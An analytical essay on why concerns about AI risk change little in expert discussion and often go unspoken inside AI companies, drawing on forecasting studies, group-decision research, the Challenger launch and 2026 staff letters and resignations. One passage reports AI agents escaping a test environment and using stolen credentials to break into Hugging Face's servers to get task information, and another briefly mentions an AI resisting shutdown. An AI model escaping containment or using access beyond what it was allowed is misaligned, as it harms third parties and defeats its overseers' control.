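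The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and mostly rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Each expert judged severity by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. This threshold is much lower than extinction, so the results are not comparable with the tournament's.

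Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, other members' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. Nobody could see who had disagreed with whom, which should have limited normative influence. But the charts showed the majority's view, so an expert could have adopted it without being convinced by the comments.

On average, the panel gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The published results focus on the panel's final estimates, and do not compare this figure with a first-round one or report how far the spread of estimates narrowed. This is understandable, since MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* aimed to find out which risks matter most and who should deal with them. But the results published so far do not show how much the exchange changed anyone's mind.

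The data are public, so somebody could work out the changes. They would have to allow for the 58 people who did not finish, because the spread of answers can narrow if people with unusual views leave. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds, which made keeping them the easiest choice.

The panel still disagreed considerably after the last round, especially about how likely the worst outcomes were. It agreed more about who was exposed to each risk. Consensus in the study meant that at least 90 percent of answers fell within one point of the median. The panel reached it on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

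Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disagreements about values, such as who ought to be responsible for it. Better evidence could in principle settle the factual disagreements but not those about values.

The experts also estimated severity a second time, assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective steps against the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent. This fits with the concerned participants who became less worried in 2023 because they expected more regulation. Colleagues who seem to disagree about how dangerous a model is may be assuming different safeguards, and could avoid an argument by first saying which ones they are assuming.

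### One-to-one conversations with AI researchers

The most encouraging figures about changing minds come from interviews Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 about the future of AI and the risks of advanced systems. According to *Interviews*, the project's page, 92 of them were randomly selected from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. Some probably worked at AI developers, but Gates did not select people by employer, so this was not a sample of developer staff.

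Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 82 replied. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 51 percent said yes and 15 percent said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

These figures look much better than those from the adversarial collaboration, but the measure is looser. The question was yes or no, so a researcher who had become slightly more interested in the subject could answer yes, and so could one who had become convinced that the worries were silly. Researchers gave their answers to the person who had interviewed them, which may have made some more likely to say yes out of politeness. There was also no comparison group, so other events in AI during the six months could explain some of the yes answers.

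The interviewees' views also had more room to change, since many had not thought much about these arguments before, whereas the forecasters had spent months on them. Gates thought people new to AI safety might have reported lasting effects more often, but was unsure. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates adds that established researchers have more developed views of the world and need much longer conversations to change them.

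None of the people who later did something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. Gates found this strange. This may just be because the new actions were small, but it is still a reason not to judge the effect of a conversation by what people say during it.

### Why the estimates moved so little

In the adversarial collaboration, much of the disagreement came from beliefs that were not specific to AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion about AI is unlikely to change either starting point.

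People who start with different estimates of the risk can accept the same evidence and remain far apart. Suppose both sides agree that a finding is five times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each person should multiply their odds of catastrophe by five. A sceptic would go from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent, and a concerned participant from 25 percent to 62.5 percent. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them would have grown from about 25 percentage points to 62.

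The groups also disagreed about what counted as good evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One sceptic said the other side "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Even a demonstration might not have settled the disagreement, because people could interpret it differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if they asked whether an AI would resist being shut down, a worried person might picture it defying a powerful government, while an unworried one might picture something harmless that technically counted as resistance.

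The question was about 2100, so little that happens by 2030 can settle it. Someone with a very low estimate also cannot consistently think a large increase is likely, because her estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If her estimate is 0.1 percent, she can give at most a 10 percent chance that it will ever reach 1 percent, because a tenth of 1 percent is 0.1 percent.

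The participants may have been right not to change their estimates. They already knew most of the arguments, and the passing of two months is not in itself a reason to change an estimate. To be consistent, a person who can predict that a discussion will make her less worried should also be less worried before it starts.

This defence is good up to a point, but it leaves out the fact that the disagreement is itself evidence. If a thoughtful person has studied the same question for weeks and arrived at an estimate 200 times yours, one of you has probably made a serious mistake, and it could be you. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical prior probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. The paper also notes that people in practice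 may well not have identical priors, and these two groups plainly did not.

Whether to defer also depends on the other side's record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results that language models achieved on three benchmarks, while the superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent.

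That is a reason for the superforecasters to trust their own sense of the pace of AI less. It is a weaker reason to accept the experts' extinction estimates, because the sceptics in the later project already expected very capable AI by 2100, and their main doubt was whether it would kill everyone. Each participant may have been reasonable to keep their estimate, but 0.12 percent and 20 percent cannot both be good estimates of the same risk.

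### How colleagues differ from these panels

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so its results don't show that discussion changes little at an AI developer. Colleagues there have chosen the same employer and often share a view of the technology before they discuss it. That shared leaning makes group polarization more likely.

Colleagues also tend to trust the same evidence. An evaluator who reports a worrying test result to her own team doesn't first have to persuade them that such tests are informative, whereas a concerned participant had to persuade a sceptic that theory was. Staff questions are also easier to settle, because they are usually about what a model can do now. It would be normal for a new result to change several people's minds in an afternoon, and the change might well be justified.

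Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought this more likely reflected informational than normative influence. The finding is another reason to expect colleagues at a developer to influence each other, since they are often in the same meetings.

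The forecasters were also freer to disagree than developer staff are. The project paid them by the hour regardless of their conclusions, and they didn't have to agree on a decision or keep working together afterwards. If five colleagues at a developer put a risk at 2 percent both before and after a review, the most likely reason their estimate didn't change is that none of them held a different view.

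## What keeps concerns out of team discussions

A team's estimate can also stay the same because someone had a worry, or knew a fact that would have worried the others, and never mentioned it. Fear is one reason, but people also keep concerns to themselves when they are not afraid of one another and all want the right answer.

### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to judge whether a model has crossed their company's threshold for hacking ability. All three know that the model scored poorly on the standard test and that an outside firm rated it below human experts. Each also knows one worrying thing. Ana saw the model do much better when she gave it more time. Ben read a log in which the model seemed to recognise the test, so its poor score may understate what it can do. Chloe heard from an early customer that the model had broken into a practice network without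 help.

Suppose each of them starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20 percent chance) that the model has crossed the threshold, and that the facts are independent evidence. Each reassuring fact halves the odds, and each warning triples them.

| What an evaluator takes into account | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The two reassuring facts | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Those facts and her own warning | 3 to 16 | 16% |
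| Those facts, her own warning and one colleague's | 9 to 16 | 36% |
| Everything the three of them know | 27 to 16 | 63% |

Each evaluator, working alone, reaches 16 percent. Because their figures match, they have nothing to argue about, and averaging or voting would still give 16 percent. If they pooled what they knew, they would reach 63 percent. This is called a hidden profile, where a group can reach the right answer only by combining facts that are each known to a single member.

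Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups use information that only some members have in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every member had read all the information, 83 percent of groups chose him. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided his good qualities among the members, so that each person saw only some of them and a weaker candidate looked better. These groups still had all the information between them, but no more than about a quarter chose the best candidate.

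The students had no obvious reason to be afraid of speaking. Stasser and Titus later offered a simpler explanation, which is that a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and n people know it, the chance that the group hears it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of the three evaluators has a 40 percent chance of mentioning a fact they know (p = 0.4), a fact known to all three comes up 78 percent of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 40 percent of the time. Three warnings, each known to a different evaluator, all come up in the same meeting only 6 percent of the time.

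*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that discussed more of their unshared facts tended to decide better. Talking through a computer instead of face to face made no difference, so moving a launch review into a chat channel would probably not help by itself.

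These experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the experimenters chose the facts so that the ones everybody knew pointed to the wrong answer. In a real review, the shared facts may well point to the right one. Nobody knows how often a launch review contains a hidden profile. Still, developers divide testing among specialists, and someone who tests for hacking ability probably doesn't read the logs of someone who tests for biological knowledge, so many relevant facts must start out with one person.

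### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Ben might also remember the log but choose not to mention it. Whether he mentions it depends partly on his team's psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody will punish a member for raising a problem or admitting an error. Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). In teams with more psychological safety, members were more likely to ask for help and discuss mistakes, and teams that did these things more tended to perform better. The study was correlational, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

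In an earlier study of hospitals, Edmondson expected better-run units to make fewer medication errors, but found that they reported more. The most likely explanation is that their staff were more willing to talk about errors. Counts of the concerns that safety teams raise can mislead for the same reason. If one team has ten problems and reports two, while another has six and reports five, the second will look worse even though it has fewer problems and is more open about them.

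Employees may stay silent even under a friendly manager. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Edmondson describe beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted, often without any bad experience with their current boss. Employees assume that the boss will take criticism of a project personally, that they need solid data or a solution before they raise a problem, and that they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public. They also assume that speaking up damages careers. Those who held these beliefs more strongly reported more silence. The belief about solid data is a particular problem for safety work, because an early warning is often a hunch about a strange log, and the model may be released before anyone has solid data.

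People also stay quiet because they expect no result. In rough terms, an employee will object if

q × B > C,

where q is the chance that her objection changes the decision, B is how much that change is worth to her, and C is what she expects objecting to cost. An engineer who thinks the stakes are very high may still say nothing if she puts q close to zero.

### Wrong guesses about colleagues

Her estimate of q depends on how many colleagues she thinks agree with her, and she may be badly wrong about that number. In pluralistic ignorance, many people hold a view privately and each wrongly thinks that few others do. Suppose six members of a team of ten privately want to delay a launch, and each would say so if she thought at least four others agreed. Each guesses that only two others do, so nobody speaks, and the silence makes all six more confident in their wrong guess.

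AI researchers have misjudged one another in this way. In 2022 Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 480 people in natural-language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked respondents for their own views and for their guesses about everyone else's. 17 percent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47 percent. Researchers who doubted this claim would therefore have overestimated how many colleagues disagreed with them, perhaps because those who believed it were more vocal.

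The survey predates ChatGPT, and its scaling question was not about danger. The survey also didn't test whether the wrong guesses kept anyone quiet. At Anthropic, some staff clearly know that others share their worries. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that when a researcher resigned publicly in September 2026, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". But people in a chat among worried colleagues may learn little about what the rest of the company thinks.

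### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, and wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C). NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. During the break, one of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch, without giving the engineers a vote. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven people on board died.

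Thiokol reversed its stated judgement in about half an hour, with no new data, but the engineers who had argued hardest for delay apparently still disagreed in private. Roger Boisjoly, one of them, told the presidential commission on the accident that he had never agreed with the launch. Testimony after a disaster can be influenced by hindsight, but Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation that same night.

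Poor pooling of information also contributed. The engineers discussed flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage, but didn't compare them with the flights that had none. When the commission later made that comparison, it found damage on all four flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F or below, and on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers also felt that NASA was asking them to prove the launch unsafe, when a safety review would normally require proof that it was safe. With the comparison, they might have been able to prove that it was unsafe.

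### Three company teams and a card game

Widder and colleagues found similar pressures in AI teams, though with much lower stakes. They studied twelve employees in three company teams. One team worked on AI hardware for factories, another advised the same company on ethical problems in its products, and the third built and assessed algorithms at a media streaming firm. They also recruited four members of an activist group concerned with policing and prison technology, to see how people talk without a company hierarchy.

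Each group played a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* for an hour and a half. One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards that name a type of user, such as a blind user, or an unexpected event, such as random crashes or locusts, and the group discusses what harm the combination could cause. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the 16 players individually, for about half an hour each, and asked how the game compared with discussions at work. Most of the study's findings about unspoken concerns come from these interviews.

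Several employees said they spoke more freely in the game because their boss was absent and nothing they said would affect their pay. One brought up the surveillance software on staff laptops, which she said she would not have been comfortable doing in front of managers. Managers could also discourage discussion without being hostile. One participant described being told, in effect, that dropping an ethical task would make her life easier.

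The ethics advisers played alongside their manager and said they did not hold back. One described the group as peers. So a manager's presence doesn't always silence a team. But this team's job was to find ethical problems, so their manager expected some criticism from them. Even so, one member thought a concern had to be significant before she would start a conversation about it, and another said there were worries she would not raise in a formal review.

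Seniority affected how openly people spoke, even without orders from a manager. One man noticed that a young colleague who had recently joined hardly spoke. A very senior participant said he would talk about anything, but might have been more cautious when he was younger. Others said people tend to agree when a senior professor speaks.

Engineers had a similar advantage. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong to her, she wondered whether she was the one who was mistaken. This could be informational influence, meaning she might have changed her mind as well as kept quiet. Deferring to him makes sense on how a system works, but less so on whether a harm to users is acceptable, because his engineering experience gives him no special authority on that question.

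At the streaming firm, one employee said that when new technology was presented at large meetings, the chat filled with praise and thumbs-up emojis, which made it hard to voice an ethical objection. Such meetings make pluralistic ignorance likely, because enthusiasts are visible and doubters look like everyone else who isn't typing. A woman on another team had been told that she was too negative, and now raised only the disagreements she felt most strongly about. If her colleagues do the same, the team may never hear several moderate concerns that would add up to a serious one.

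Participants also described time pressure, and some engineers dismissed possible harms as edge cases that would never happen. Discussions tended to jump to whatever technical fix the team could make, and concerns that needed a wider change fell outside the "scope". When one employee's colleague raised the climate impact of large language models in a big team meeting, the response was roughly that management had told them to use the models, so they were.

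A team can set a concern aside by calling it out of scope, without saying it is wrong. For example, an evaluator in a launch review might say she is worried that a model manipulates its users, and be told that the meeting is about hacking and biological weapons. Her colleagues may be right that another group should handle the concern, but if no such group exists, nobody will deal with it. Dividing up roles has a similar effect. One man in the factory team said that ethics wasn't his job because the company had a specialist committee, while others on his team thought this kind of separation was a serious problem.

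During the game, people raised things that had not come up in ordinary meetings. When the "random crashes" card came up, a man on the factory team told his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team built physical systems and often discussed safety, but he had never told them. The hidden-profile experiments imitate this kind of unshared knowledge, although here it surfaced because of a random card, without anyone looking for it.

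The openness probably doesn't last. A participant who had run similar exercises said that people became defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues doubt that such games lead directly to changes in products, and think they are more useful for showing people which colleagues share their concerns.

The activists, who had no managers, also felt pressure. One said she would have joked more in a less critical group, and felt she ought to stay on topic. Members of a safety team that admires vigilance could likewise feel uncomfortable saying that a model seems fine.

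The study measured people's willingness to speak, mostly through self-report. It did not measure whether discussion changed their beliefs, since nobody rated a danger before and after talking about it. The sample was tiny, and the products were far from frontier models. The teams had also agreed to give researchers access when many others refused, so they may have been more open than average. If so, concerns probably go unspoken more often elsewhere.

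### Who bears the risk of raising a concern

Noticing a problem is often easier than getting it resolved. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an industry should exist at all. Engineers are relatively powerful employees, but many could not get their concerns resolved because their personal circumstances were insecure or their organisation had reasons not to act. In the terms used above, q was low and C was high.

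The same problem affects people whose job is to raise concerns. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They found product teams mostly agreeable, but ethics staff struggled when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because no senior manager had an incentive to back them against a colleague's product. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training the model, when any serious change meant a delay. One interviewee said it was risky to be very loud about wanting more brakes, since the process had no place for it.

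Performance targets made concerns even harder to raise. Companies judged teams on measures such as revenue and user numbers. Like the Thiokol engineers, people who wanted to wait bore the burden of proof, and ethics staff had to show that a harm was costing more than the fix would. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to find evidence that slowing the platform down would lose less money than leaving it alone, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong.

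Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to get anything done. One intern had three bosses in three months. Staff presumably need time to learn which managers will listen to bad news, and they have to start again after each reorganisation.

Because formal procedures offered so little support, the risk of raising concerns fell on individuals. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who would spot a problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees thought this burden was heavier for people from marginalised backgrounds, who often felt most obliged to speak up.

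Managers may not notice that anything is missing. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside the ethics teams who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said fairness issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the business several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been sincere, since leaders have little reason to suspect problems if nobody brings them any. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew personally. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

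A checklist can make concerns easier to raise. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) describes an AI fairness checklist that Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed with 48 practitioners. Some practitioners feared that raising concerns would hurt their careers or lead colleagues to label them troublemakers. With a checklist, an employee who asks an awkward question is just following the list. But a concern missing from the list may become harder to raise because it looks out of scope.

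More recent interviews suggest that the pressures persist. Nine AI practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. A sample of nine is too small to show how common this is, and the study was about bias rather than dangerous capabilities.

### Concerns that come out softened

A concern raised in a meeting can still lose much of its force because of how it is worded. One of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Instead, she offered to help them make a better product, which everyone could support. This was sensible and probably achieved more than a lecture would have, but a team that hears a concern described as a quality problem may rank it with other quality problems and fix it after the launch.

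*Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and colleagues, 2026) found something similar at a management consulting firm. Staff rated several themes in a survey, then discussed them with an AI voice interviewer in the same session. In 20 to 41 percent of the 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, the employee gave a favourable rating but later voiced a substantive concern. Even then, people softened their concerns, deflected responsibility and held back. How much they protected themselves was related to how legitimate they thought the exercise was.

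Someone can honestly give a project a good rating and still have a concern, because they may think it is mostly fine but see a problem in it. But the result suggests that tick-box surveys such as Anthropic's can miss these concerns. An employee who ticks "unlikely" may have seen one alarming thing that nobody hears about unless somebody asks her to explain her answer.

### Shares and exit contracts

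Staff at frontier developers often receive part of their pay in shares, which usually become theirs only if they stay for a set period. This can make objecting expensive. Suppose an engineer is waiting for shares worth $2 million and thinks that opposing a launch would add 3 percentage points to her chance of losing her job before she gets them. Objecting would then have an expected cost of $60,000, even though she would probably keep her job.

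An employee who owns shares can also lose money by winning the argument. If her objection delays the launch and the company's value falls by 1 percent, her holding loses another $20,000. A salary doesn't have this effect. But a catastrophe could make the shares worthless, so an employee who thinks one is likely has a financial reason to speak. Which incentive is stronger depends on how likely she privately thinks a catastrophe is, and owning shares gives her a reason to believe it is unlikely.

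Contracts can also discourage people from speaking up when they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then told former employees it would not enforce the agreements. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

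These terms restricted what people could say after leaving. Many OpenAI staff learned of them only on their way out, so the terms can't explain much silence in earlier team meetings. They may matter more now that employees know about them and could reasonably wonder what else the company might do to a critic. Confidentiality agreements do limit what outsiders learn. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and non-disclosure agreements were among the reasons people gave for declining.

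Some staff worry more about losing influence than about losing money. In March 2024, TIME covered a report commissioned by the US State Department. The consultancy Gladstone AI had spoken to more than 200 experts for it, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some shared safety concerns privately but expected to lose their say in later decisions if they went public. Staff can reason the same way about internal meetings, staying quiet about one model to save their credibility for a more dangerous one, but they risk doing this at every release.

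### What frontier staff report

Direct evidence about staff silence at frontier developers is patchy and comes mostly from journalists and campaigners. Some insiders quoted in the campaign text *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* did not understand or trust their company's internal reporting channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Such consequences are hard for a company to disprove, since an employee who gets a dull project after raising a concern cannot tell whether the two are connected.

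Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for the protection of AI employees, over a campaign that asked the company's staff about internal whistleblowing channels. This suggests that the company dislikes such questions, but other companies have published their whistleblowing policies.

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*). *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (Morales, 2026, Tom's Hardware) adds that some employees thought executives were out of touch with the risks. These reports are good evidence that some staff are worried. But the same people may have told their managers exactly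 what they told a reporter, so the reports are weak evidence that staff keep their concerns to themselves at work.

Some staff do speak up inside their companies. Six people told The Irish Times that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. AIWI found that six publicly named whistleblowers had tried internal channels first. But these whistleblowers were willing to take a public risk, so they were probably much more willing than most staff to take a smaller one in private.

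AIWI and Coventry University are running a survey that may give a better picture. They are asking staff at six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. They have promised a report, but a short search found no results yet. Respondents choose whether to take part and need not name their employer, so the answers will not show what share of staff stay silent. The organisers also say on the survey page that they collect no metadata, then say that they monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, which might put off nervous employees.

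So far, the reports show more about where worried staff talk than about what they leave unsaid in meetings. A dozen employees across several companies told The Irish Times that many AI researchers had discussed their fears in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. At a dinner, an engineer can find out whether anyone agrees with her before raising a concern in front of her manager.

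## How concern spreads among staff through resignations, group chats and open letters

In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, several researchers resigned publicly, and people still at the companies began to post their own estimates of the chance of human extinction. These events may mean that hundreds of people had changed their minds about the danger, but the opinions people express in public can also shift suddenly when their private beliefs have hardly changed.

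### Thresholds and hidden preferences

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple account of how action spreads through a group. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose all ten members of a team privately think a launch is unsafe. One has a threshold of 0 and will say so even if nobody else does. Another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. The first speaker prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all ten have spoken.

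If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps only because she took out a mortgage, then nobody joins the first person when she speaks, because everyone else is waiting to hear at least two people. A manager would see the whole team objecting in the first case and one unhappy employee in the second, although the two teams could have the same private views.

If F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, the number who have spoken after each round is

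n(t+1) = F(n(t)), starting from n(0) = 0,

and the process stops when F(n) = n. In the first team F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, and so on up to F(9) = 10. In the second, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so it stops at one speaker.

| Situation | Thresholds | Team members who speak |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 |
| Second person more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 1 |
| The same cautious team, after hearing one outsider speak | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 |
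| The same cautious team, after news that lowers each threshold above 0 by one | 0, 1, 1, 2 … 8 | 10 |
| Original team, after news that raises every threshold by one | 1, 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 0 |

The economist Timur Kuran explained where such thresholds come from, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People often misstate their views under social pressure, which he called preference falsification. Pretending is uncomfortable, and a person speaks up when

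D > P(n),

where D is the discomfort of hiding her view and P(n) is the penalty she expects for voicing it when n others already have. The penalty usually falls as n grows.

Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. He also warned that people who had been fairly content under the old regime had reason to claim afterwards that they had always opposed it. The same caution applies to employees who say they were worried all along.

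When more staff voice concern, they may have become more worried, or they may feel safer saying what they already thought. Even if they have become more worried, their colleagues may not have influenced them. Staff who read the same bad news may react independently, just as people in a street open their umbrellas when it starts to rain without copying one another.

### The July break-in and the open letter

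In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents wanted information they needed for a task. Nine people told The New York Times, in a story The Irish Times republished, that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then gathered to discuss what to do, and that many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly.

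The timing suggests a shared reaction to the news, but staff also discussed it with one another almost at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of their alarm came from the event and how much from the conversations. Some may have been worried already. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a claim by the commentator Andrew Curran that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies began to shift in June, because of what they saw in internal tests. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, staff were responding to evidence that outsiders did not have.

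On 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its website soon listed 1,171, and a day after the launch Zvi Mowshowitz put the number at 1,224 (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By 9 September it had passed 1,300 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

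More than four-fifths of those people had signed by the end of the first day. Relatively few others seem to have signed because they saw the published names. A cascade could still have happened earlier, while colleagues were showing each other the draft, but it would not appear in the public counts.

Signing also took less courage than it might seem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies responded with sympathetic posts, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic staff who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, and some may have felt a little pressure to do so.

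The wording also made the letter easier to sign. Mowshowitz pointed out that the signatories asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, avoided words such as "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. Employees who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and those who put it at 50 percent could both sign. The letter is good evidence that many staff wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down, but weak evidence of how dangerous they thought their own company's models were.

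John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. With common knowledge, employees know that their colleagues agree with them, and they also know that everyone else knows it. This remedies pluralistic ignorance, so Schulman's reason is more about making a view visible than adopting a new one. Stephanie Chan, another signatory, described something closer to a change of belief. She had worked in AI for a decade, and the pace of progress kept surprising her even though she repeatedly revised her predictions.

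The letter came out days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* noted. But the letter is about the automation of AI research and does not mention Hugging Face, and collecting more than 1,100 signatures probably took longer than a few days. The break-in may have led more people to sign without being the reason for the letter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

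In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. His post had more than 115 million views when The Free Press Journal published *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there vested, so resigning cost him money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that his worry was about where the industry was heading.

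In a thread quoted by Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. The behaviour he described is very close to preference falsification.

Several people then spoke publicly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. If so, a junior engineer who hides her worries to avoid alarming her managers may be less worried than they are. Within the week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that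 he was worried AI would kill everyone.

This looks like the cautious team in the table, which starts to talk after one outsider speaks, and the staff messages support that reading. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", and another added, "Jacob took the group chat public." Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that The New York Times saw the chat, so these remarks don't depend on anybody's memory. For the employees who wrote them, the resignation had made public a concern they already had.

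Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said in the New York Times story republished by The Irish Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. He said there was now "a bit of a dam break". His organisation benefits if people believe this, but his account is consistent with the chat.

Other evidence suggests that some researchers really had become more alarmed. Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his concern, and described "a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober, even-handed researchers inside the companies were "now sounding terrified". Coxon's account is better evidence because he was describing his own mind. Bahat could report only how people sounded, and a researcher who had just stopped hiding an old fear would sound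 the same as one who had just become frightened.

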